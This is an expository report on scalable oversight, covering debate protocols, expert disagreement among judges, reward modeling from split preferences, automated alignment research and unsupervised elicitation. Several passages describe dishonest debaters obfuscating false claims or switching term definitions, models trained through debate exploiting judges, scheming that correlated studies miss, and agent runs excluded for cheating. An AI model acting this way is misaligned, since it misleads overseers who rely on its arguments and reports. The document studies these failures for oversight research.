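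In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued over a question about a science-fiction story that they could read but the judges could not. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an earlier experiment of this kind, for which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges in that experiment were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

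### Ruling on one small step

Debate is meant to spare the judge from having to understand the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second replies that one step relies on a software library that doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

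This works only if the judge's ruling on the last step is reliable. A judge can easily look up a version number, but in law and medicine the last step may be what experts dispute. Suppose Psychiatrists A and C from the first section judged a debate over whether a chatbot's reply made its limits clear. The debaters might soon narrow the question to whether an AI must always say that it is an AI. Each psychiatrist could answer that in seconds, but A would say no and C would say yes, so they would reach opposite verdicts even though the debate had found the exact point in dispute.

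The mathematical theory of debate doesn't address disagreement between judges. It represents the human judge as an *oracle*, a function that gives a fixed answer to any question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that proofs that do this treat human judgments as defining what is correct. Judges A and C would be two different oracles, so a debate could satisfy the theory and still give A's answer when A judged and C's when C did.

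Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their rulings on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) uses a more realistic model, in which people give each possible answer with some probability. Asking enough people removes random noise, but it doesn't remove systematic error or settle a dispute between schools of thought.

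### Prover-estimator debate

Early forms of debate were also vulnerable to a dishonest debater who split a false claim into parts so that nobody could find the false one. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, and so loses. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

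Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, gives the opponent an easier job. A prover argues for an answer, and the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule connects the two. For example, the claim might be true only if every subclaim is.
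3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, a human judge rules on the remaining subclaim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling.

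Bob gains whatever Alice loses. Later rounds carry more points, so the human ruling counts most.

In the prime number example, suppose one range in ten contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't pick out a range where Bob's figure is far off.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win by splitting the claim in a *stable* way. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can win on average with a comparable amount of computing, whether or not the argument is stable.

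Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a much larger doubt about the whole. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for every ε and however the errors are related. (The 2026 version corrects the original definition, which had led to an error in the main proof.)

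For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. One in four of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, one wrong step in the ten makes it fail, so ρ is 10. If Alice is honest but has only unstable arguments, she may lose. The protocol can therefore fail to confirm a true answer, but in theory it shouldn't reward false ones.

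### A protocol that picks steps at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must support Alice's answer to the claim, or Alice loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for the argument. If it is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
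4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds that come from the same calculation, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the human judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if the ruling matches Alice's answer.

Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so one picked at random has about a one in four chance of being false. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 support it, a single false subclaim would reverse the majority, and Bob would object in step 3.

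If Alice's original answer is wrong, Alice loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false answer 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking every branch would take nearly a million rulings. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and recording the answers.

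The proof assumes the judge is always right. Suppose instead the judge is wrong about a random 10% of the final subclaims. An honest Alice would lose 10% of debates, while a dishonest Alice might lose as few as 11.25%. Telling the two apart would take thousands of rulings and a very accurate estimate of the judge's error rate.

Stability also doesn't help when experts apply different standards. Suppose 20 of the 66 supporting studies are observational, and one school of doctors doesn't count such studies as evidence. For a judge from that school, only 46 of the 99 studies support the drug, so the claim is false. In a one-round debate, that judge would rule against Alice about 30% of the time, while a judge who accepts observational studies would never do so. The same answer from Alice would therefore look honest or dishonest depending on the judge.

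### Ten steps and three experts

Suppose an argument has ten independent steps and fails if any of them is wrong. Three experts read it. One thinks each step is 92% likely to be right, another 95% and the third 98%. They would hardly notice their disagreement on any single step. But the first expert should give the whole argument a probability of 0.92¹⁰, or 0.43, while the others should give it 0.60 and 0.82. If they accept an argument only when it is more likely right than wrong, the first expert rejects this one and the other two accept it.

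The table also shows 1 − ρε, the lowest probability each expert could hold if the possible errors were related in the worst way. The last column applies the same confidence levels to the 99 studies, two-thirds of which support the drug.

| Confidence in each step or study | Ten steps, independent | Ten steps, worst case | Majority of studies, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
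| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

All three experts accept the claim about the drug, even in the worst case. Stability therefore protects a verdict against small differences in how strict the experts are. But a limit of 4 would rule out the ten-step argument even if every step were true.

Alice could get around the limit by grouping the ten steps into four bundles of two or three. Each level would then pass Bob's check, but the experts' overall probabilities would still be 0.43, 0.60 and 0.82. If only one step were false, Bob might still have only a 1 in 12 chance of picking it.

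A human ruling at the end would not show which expert was right about the odds. A ruling that a step is correct fits a confidence of 92% almost as well as one of 98%. A tester would need rulings on dozens of similar steps to tell the two apart, and the experts would have to accept those rulings.

### What a safety case asks of human judges

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Debate would train the system to give correct answers, and an AI model that imitates human judges would decide most of the debates.

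The argument depends on *bounded systematic error* in two places. Human judgments must not be wrong in a consistent direction too often, and the model that imitates the judges must not depart from them in a consistent direction too often. Random mistakes matter less, because they should cancel out over many rounds of training.

Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring the first kind of error with trial debates. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, developers could compare the judges' rulings with the truth, although good results there might not carry over to other fields. In fields without checkable answers, developers could at least check whether the rulings look reasonable and whether the judges fall for known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that judges may also have unknown biases, and that nobody knows how much systematic error would be acceptable. Wei Dai, commenting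 on Irving's post, likewise asked how to choose the tolerated error rate.

Fischman's lower limit on error offers another check that needs no answer key. If judges disagreed about 20% of the final steps, and each step had a right answer, developers who tolerate a 5% error rate would know that the judges had exceeded it. Agreement would not show that the judges were accurate enough, because they could agree on a wrong answer.

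For indeterminate questions, "systematic error" has no clear meaning, since there is no right answer to measure it against. Buhl and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by excluding value judgments and restricting the system to research questions on which they expect people to be less biased. A developer using the same argument for medical or legal advice would have to address it. The sketch lets the simulated judge represent either an average of several people or a sample of them, and for A and C the two would give different results. A sample, for instance, would give A's view in one debate and C's in the next.

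Contested terms create another risk. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, and that judges who each see only one subclaim might not notice. For example, a debater could use the Greulich–Pyle atlas to say that a girl's bone age is 13.2 years, then predict her adult height from tables designed for bone ages from the RUS–CHN method. A judge could correctly accept each step, but the conclusion would be wrong.

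The sketch describes getting good human input as one of the hardest parts of the case. Its suggestions include giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong.

### Judges with opposed beliefs

The best evidence on judges who start from different views comes from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The participants judged 121 claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Each person first recorded an answer, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and answered again. The study collected 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

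| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and skeptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but for skeptics it was small enough that it could be due to chance. The consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right. When it argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the true one, only 49% of them kept the true answer.

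Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. After consultancy, in which judges heard only one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%. After debate they scored 0.231, which is only slightly better.

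The two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 71.1% and 69.0%, but they could still have disagreed on anything from 2% to 60% of the claims. This report is mainly about disagreement among experts, whereas these judges were members of the public, and experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Debate helped people who disagreed move toward answers that specialists had settled, but this doesn't show what it would do for specialists who disagree.

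### Human judges and weaker AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 507 people in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and the rest with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

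Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is encouraging but less certain than it looks. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged the debates in this condition, so the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, which left it more room to improve.

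Combining judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Models that already answer most questions correctly have little to gain from a debate, and very weak ones may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one.

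The researchers also had AI judges discuss the debates in panels, after prompting some judges to hold a true general belief and others a false one. In three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In seven-judge panels with different models and personas, they abandoned correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). This is a reason for testers who use AI panels to choose judges that differ from one another.

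### Debate as a source of reward labels

Developers can also use a judge's verdict as a reward label, which tells a model during training whether its answer was good. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate makes these labels more accurate. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. The judge saw the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

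Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of strong and weak models, raising macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points (or by 7 for one pair with a simpler prompt), but had no measurable effect for the other two. The gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals made no difference.

Based on only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. On contested questions, a tester could read the transcripts to see whether the judge checked any claims, but couldn't show that the critic was better at recognizing wrong answers, because that comparison requires an answer key.

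### Working together instead of arguing

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a joint search for the truth. They gave two strong models hard multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. In each turn, both models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step that explained their disagreement. Each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker model read the discussion and gave a verdict.

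The judges were right 62.1% of the time on average after the collaborative format, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate and 57.0% when the two models argued separately without seeing each other's case. The collaborative format beat standard debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets.

The judge had very little effect on this result, accepting the two models' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. The models nearly always agreed by the end, so almost all errors came from cases where they had settled on the same wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps". The stronger model in each pair had been right on an average of 64.6% of these questions before any discussion. A judge who knew which model was stronger and always believed it would have done slightly better than the collaborative format.

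### Success without an answer key

All four experiments score the judges against a settled answer.

| Experiment | Who judged | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People with opposed beliefs | Labels that experts checked against journal articles |
| Carro and colleagues | People and AI models | Statements the researchers wrote, without checks by specialists |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Program tests and exact puzzle solutions |
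| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Published benchmark answers |

The results therefore apply best to contested questions that have a right answer, such as whether a lump is cancer. A debate might draw a radiologist's attention to a faint sign they had missed, as discussion did for retina specialists. When a question has no right answer, accuracy is not a meaningful score, and a tester has to decide what else a debate should achieve.

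A debate could succeed by exposing the point in dispute. To measure this, a tester could have experts from each school judge the same debate separately and name the step that decided their verdict. If A and C both named the step about whether an AI must say that it is an AI, the debate would have succeeded, even if they reached opposite verdicts. Neither of the two theoretical protocols is designed to find this point. Alice picks the steps where Bob's estimates look wrong, and in the October protocol Bob picks at random, so a single debate may never reach the step that divides the experts.

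Debate can also aim to leave judges with calibrated uncertainty. The Brier score can't measure this directly without a right answer. But after the debate, a judge could estimate what share of specialists would accept the claim, and the tester could compare that estimate with a new panel's votes. A judge who said 55% when the panel split 60–40 would have learned more from the debate than one who was certain of either answer.

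A tester might also aim for the same verdict whoever judges. This aim is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread, since judges also agree when a debater has misled them all. It would help to mix questions that have a right answer, such as those about lumps with biopsy results, with questions that don't, such as those about bone age that name no method. With a good format, the judges should come to agree about the lumps and stay divided about the bone ages. If they end up agreeing equally often on both, the format is probably just persuading them, whether or not there is a right answer.

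### When to argue and when to collaborate

The main argument for an adversarial format is that one debater always has a reason to look for the flaw in the other's case. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Debate also doesn't depend on both models being honest, whereas Jiang and colleagues assume that their models mostly follow instructions and reason reliably. Debate also keeps both sides of the case on the record, as happens when an appeals judge dissents.

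But debaters try to win over their particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which models trained through debate learned to exploit the judge. If experts belong to different schools, a debater can win over the judge without misleading anyone. It can emphasize the missing disclaimer if C is judging, or the referral to a doctor if A is. Assigning positions to debaters can also create a dispute where none exists, or reduce three defensible bone ages to two.

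Collaboration suits disagreements that come from slips or missing information, because one side can accept the correction. It also seems to suit weak judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the collaborative format beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

On indeterminate questions, however, pressure to agree is a serious fault. Two models that began with different bone-age methods might settle on one of them, and the judge would almost certainly accept the result without learning that specialists use others. The format allows the models to finish without agreeing, which may be the best outcome for an indeterminate question, but it earns no credit on a test that counts only correct answers.

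The two formats could be used in sequence. Two models would first work together to clear up factual errors and find the crux, with no reward for agreeing. They would then argue the crux before judges from each school, who would vote separately and could say both answers are defensible. If the judges divided by school, the tester would record the crux and the votes rather than adding rounds until one side gave in.

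## Training models on contested expert judgment

To train a model on expert judgments, a developer has to turn them into a *reward*, a number measuring how good each answer is. Training makes high-reward answers more likely. When the experts disagree, how the developer calculates the reward determines whose view the model learns.

One method grades answers against a rubric and uses the scores as the reward. Suppose two schools of psychiatrists score three replies to a suicidal user on a scale of 1 to 5. One school gives a 5 to a reply that sends the user straight to a crisis line and a 1 to a reply that keeps the user talking. The other school does the reverse, and both give 3.5 to a reply that does some of each. The average scores are 3, 3 and 3.5, so training favors the mixed reply, which neither school thinks is best.

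Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises". The three psychiatrists in their study disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and in interviews they described different priorities, such as safety or keeping the user engaged. The researchers warn that a model trained on averages could behave incoherently, but they did not test this by training one. A compromise may also be sensible when nobody knows which approach is right.

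The other common method is preference comparison, in which an expert sees two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts a score for any answer.

### What a reward model learns from a 60–40 split

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that an expert prefers A is

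P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of experts prefer A and 40% prefer B. The formula fits best when r_A − r_B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Very different groups of experts would produce the same gap:

| Why 60% of the choices favor A | How often an expert asked twice would repeat their choice | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| Every expert slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time | 52% | 0.41 |
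| Six experts in ten always pick A and four always pick B | 100% | 0.41 |
| Experts pick A for its length 20% of the time and otherwise guess | 52% | 0.41 |

A standard reward model uses only the share of choices for each answer, so it can't distinguish a mild shared preference from a sharp division. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two answers' scores. When 60% of choices favor one answer, more comparisons would estimate that share more precisely without revealing its cause. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) similarly proves that when raters are inattentive, neither more data nor a larger reward model can, without further assumptions, separate what they value from what they pick by default.

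The choices also don't show how strongly the experts feel. If six experts think A is slightly better and four think it is dangerous, A still gets the higher reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a preference alone does not show which criteria decided it.

Later training can turn the small gap between A and B into a near-certainty that the model will give A. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. If the original model gives A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds in favor of A become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. A user would then have little chance of learning that four experts in ten prefer B.

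Comparisons have one advantage over scores, which is that two experts will still rank answers in the same order if one is stricter by the same amount on every answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four LLM judges label answers to legal questions. The judges agreed only modestly on whether an answer was faithful to its sources (Fleiss' kappa of 0.379), but 91.7% of the resulting preferences kept their direction when the judges changed, and only 1.2% reversed. The models may share blind spots, so a panel of lawyers could produce more reversals.

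### Learning the division

A developer who wants the reward to reflect a division among experts needs more information than anonymous choices between pairs of answers provide. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), rankings of three or more answers can supply it. Suppose half the experts rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. The full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided experts produce only two of the six possible rankings that random ranking would produce.

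Fang and colleagues instead give each answer an average reward and a spread, which is wide when opinions differ. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether it meets a low threshold and one for whether it meets a high threshold.

An example with the low bar at 0 and the high bar at 1 shows why this works. If 84% of experts think an answer clears the low bar and 16% think it clears the high one, their judgments fit a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is about 2, so the experts are equally favorable overall but much more divided.

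The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with split preferences, but the extra labels came from other reward models and LLM judges. Each label depended on whether a single score passed a threshold, and a single score can't show that four in ten experts reject an answer. A bell curve also has only one peak, so it would represent two opposed schools as one group with widely varying opinions.

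Other methods record who gave each label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while preserving systematic differences between groups. Models trained on the resulting labels did significantly better than models trained on labels combined conventionally. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) adds a term for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula to preserve differences in how individual clinicians judge mental-health cases.

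These methods would help with the ten doctors who follow rival guidelines if the developer knew which guideline each doctor followed. The developer would still have to decide how to use the two sets of rewards. They could train the model to follow the guideline that more of the doctors follow, ask the user which guideline applies, or explain both.

### Nine experts and one small model

Keeping experts separate works only if a model can learn each expert's standard. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They also described their backgrounds and criteria and explained their scores on some examples.

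The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, give the same scores as each expert. They fine-tuned it on a few of each expert's scores or used *model editing*, which changes selected weights to insert new information. The table shows how often the model matched five of the experts exactly.

| Expert | Original model | Fine-tuned | Edited with the expert's background | Edited with background and stated criteria |
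|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 34% | 34% | 36% |
| C | 2% | 29% | 23% | 21% |
| D | 9% | 46% | 20% | 20% |
| E | 18% | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| G | 15% | 31% | 32% | 18% |

Lin and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed. But the original model matched A's scores on 34% of proposals and C's on only 2%, so if A and C scored the same proposals, they must have given different scores at least 31% of the time.

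The researchers conclude that experts are harder to match when their scoring is far from the model's initial behavior. This conclusion fits the editing results better than the fine-tuning results. Fine-tuning took Expert D from the second-lowest match rate to the highest, while Expert E started higher than D and barely improved. A model may easily learn to match an expert who is consistently harsher than it is, even if the two rarely agree at first.

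Adding the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they described their criteria differently afterward. Model editing itself may also have contributed, since researchers have mostly used it to correct facts.

Accuracy also varied by dimension, averaging between 33% and 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a five-point scale would score 20%, so 4% suggests the model's scores were consistently too high or too low. That kind of error should be easier to correct than an inability to recognize what experts consider innovative.

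The experts' own standards also shifted. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. The fine-tuned model matched the experts 33% of the time on average, so it may have agreed with them nearly as often as they agreed with themselves. The comparison is rough, because the rescored proposals may have been unusual and 37.5% could mean three of only eight scores.

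### Approval and correctness

Some developers plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make more capable AI systems behave as intended, and to have people judge the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

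Training on expert judgment is a concern for tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. Competent researchers may disagree, but the question of whether the more capable model is safe has a right answer. Training on human approval teaches an AI that does research to produce work that reviewers accept, which is not always correct.

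Training also changes which errors remain. Suppose an AI researcher's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers can recognize 80. If training removes 90% of the recognizable errors and none of the others, 28 remain, including 20 that reviewers can't recognize. The reports are much better, but the share of errors that reviewers can't recognize has risen from 20% to 71%. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for.

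Even sound studies can mislead a reader who combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance the model is scheming, and each study would miss scheming half the time. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce that chance to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, they may all miss scheming together, and the chance is still 33%.

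In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment the decisive experiment may be releasing a dangerous system. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) likewise argues that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe. Debate and other oversight methods may help, but Bowkis and colleagues note that these methods leave some steps on which experts disagree and lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

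### Replies to the institute

One reply is that much alignment research doesn't depend on open-ended approval. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that experimental alignment work resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measured success with benchmarks. For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

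Twenty-eight human researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the human researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The study excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating.

This is a strong result for problems that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues cite the institute's argument and present their tasks as safer because fixed benchmarks determine whether a method works. Their study therefore narrows the range of research the argument applies to, but it does not settle who would check the benchmarks if AI systems wrote those too.

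A second reply is that people will trust AI-written research less. In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a commenter expects the main harm to be lost productivity, because millions of AI-written papers would persuade people only as much as thousands of human-written ones. That seems realistic for careful readers, but trusting each paper less doesn't correct for errors the papers share. If a hundred papers each raise the odds that a model is safe by only 10%, a reader who treats them as independent will raise the odds almost 14,000-fold.

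Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, argues that engineers can measure whether a test covered the situations that matter, so less depends on unaided judgment. The commenter accepts that measuring coverage doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence.

### Training without direct expert labels

Developers might avoid contested labels by training a model only on questions with agreed answers and relying on it to be equally truthful on harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*. For example, a developer could train a model on lumps with biopsy results and use it on lumps that nobody biopsied. But doctors choose which lumps to biopsy, so the two groups differ, and without biopsies the developer can't check whether the training carried over.

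*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no outside labels. It tries to draw out what a model already knows by looking for answers that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, Internal Coherence Maximization. The method gives a set of labels a high score if the model can predict each label from the others, and subtracts points for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one math problem correct.

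The procedure starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, assigns it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck early on.

On tests of math and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct answers. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on math and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standards.

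The method did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because that rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems. An expert's unusual but defensible standard could be just as hard to recover.

### Anthropic's tests of both approaches

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches under less convenient conditions, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods prompted the model with its own earlier labels, a stand-in for Internal Coherence Maximization that needs less compute. Others used *probes*, which are classifiers based on a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers trained the easy-to-hard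 probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

| Challenge | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Something stands out more than truth | Math solutions, one of which a character in the prompt endorses | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| Something stands out more than truth | Political statements, with a prompt asking whether they are factually correct | All but one type of method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy |
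| Nearly all training examples are of one kind | Computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe | Only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller |
| Some questions have no definite answer | Math solutions mixed with political value judgments | Every method was about as confident on politics as on math, or more so |

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a March 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, describes a final test that measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the math questions. A method that was confident about math and unsure about politics would get close to 100%, and one that was equally confident about both would get 50%. No method reached 60%. It also reports that one prompting method marked every liberal answer correct.

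A developer who used such a method on contested medical questions might get answers from one school of thought with no sign that another exists. Combining several probes, or the two approaches, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

The tests are limited to models from 2024, and the researchers did not try fine-tuning, which might generalize better than probes. Some methods also did badly on the last test because they had learned to tell math from politics, which would be less likely if all the questions came from one field. The most worrying problem, whatever the model, is that the researchers could see these failures because they had the right answers, and a developer who needed these methods would not have them.

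### When each school is consistent

The blood pressure guidelines show what consistency can establish. The table shows whether to start medication for low-risk patients whose lifestyle changes have not worked, first under the American threshold (130/80) and then under the European one (140/90). It also includes a third set of answers.

| Systolic pressure (diastolic below 80) | American threshold | European threshold | Inconsistent answers |
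|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | No | No | No |
| 134 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 138 | Yes | No | No |
| 145 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last set contains a mistake, because it recommends treating a patient at 134 but not an otherwise identical one at 138. Checking for consistency can catch such mistakes. But the American and European answers are both free of contradictions, and within each set a model could easily predict one answer from the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that maximizing coherence favors answers to which the original model already assigns a high probability, so the search would probably settle on whichever threshold was more probable under that model. If its training text contained more American medicine than European, the search could choose the American threshold for that reason alone.

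*Peer prediction* uses a different kind of consistency. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards a model when its answer helps another model, the predictor, guess what others will answer. If seeing model A's answer raises the probability the predictor gives to model B's answer from 25% to 50%, model A earns ln 2, or about 0.69 points.

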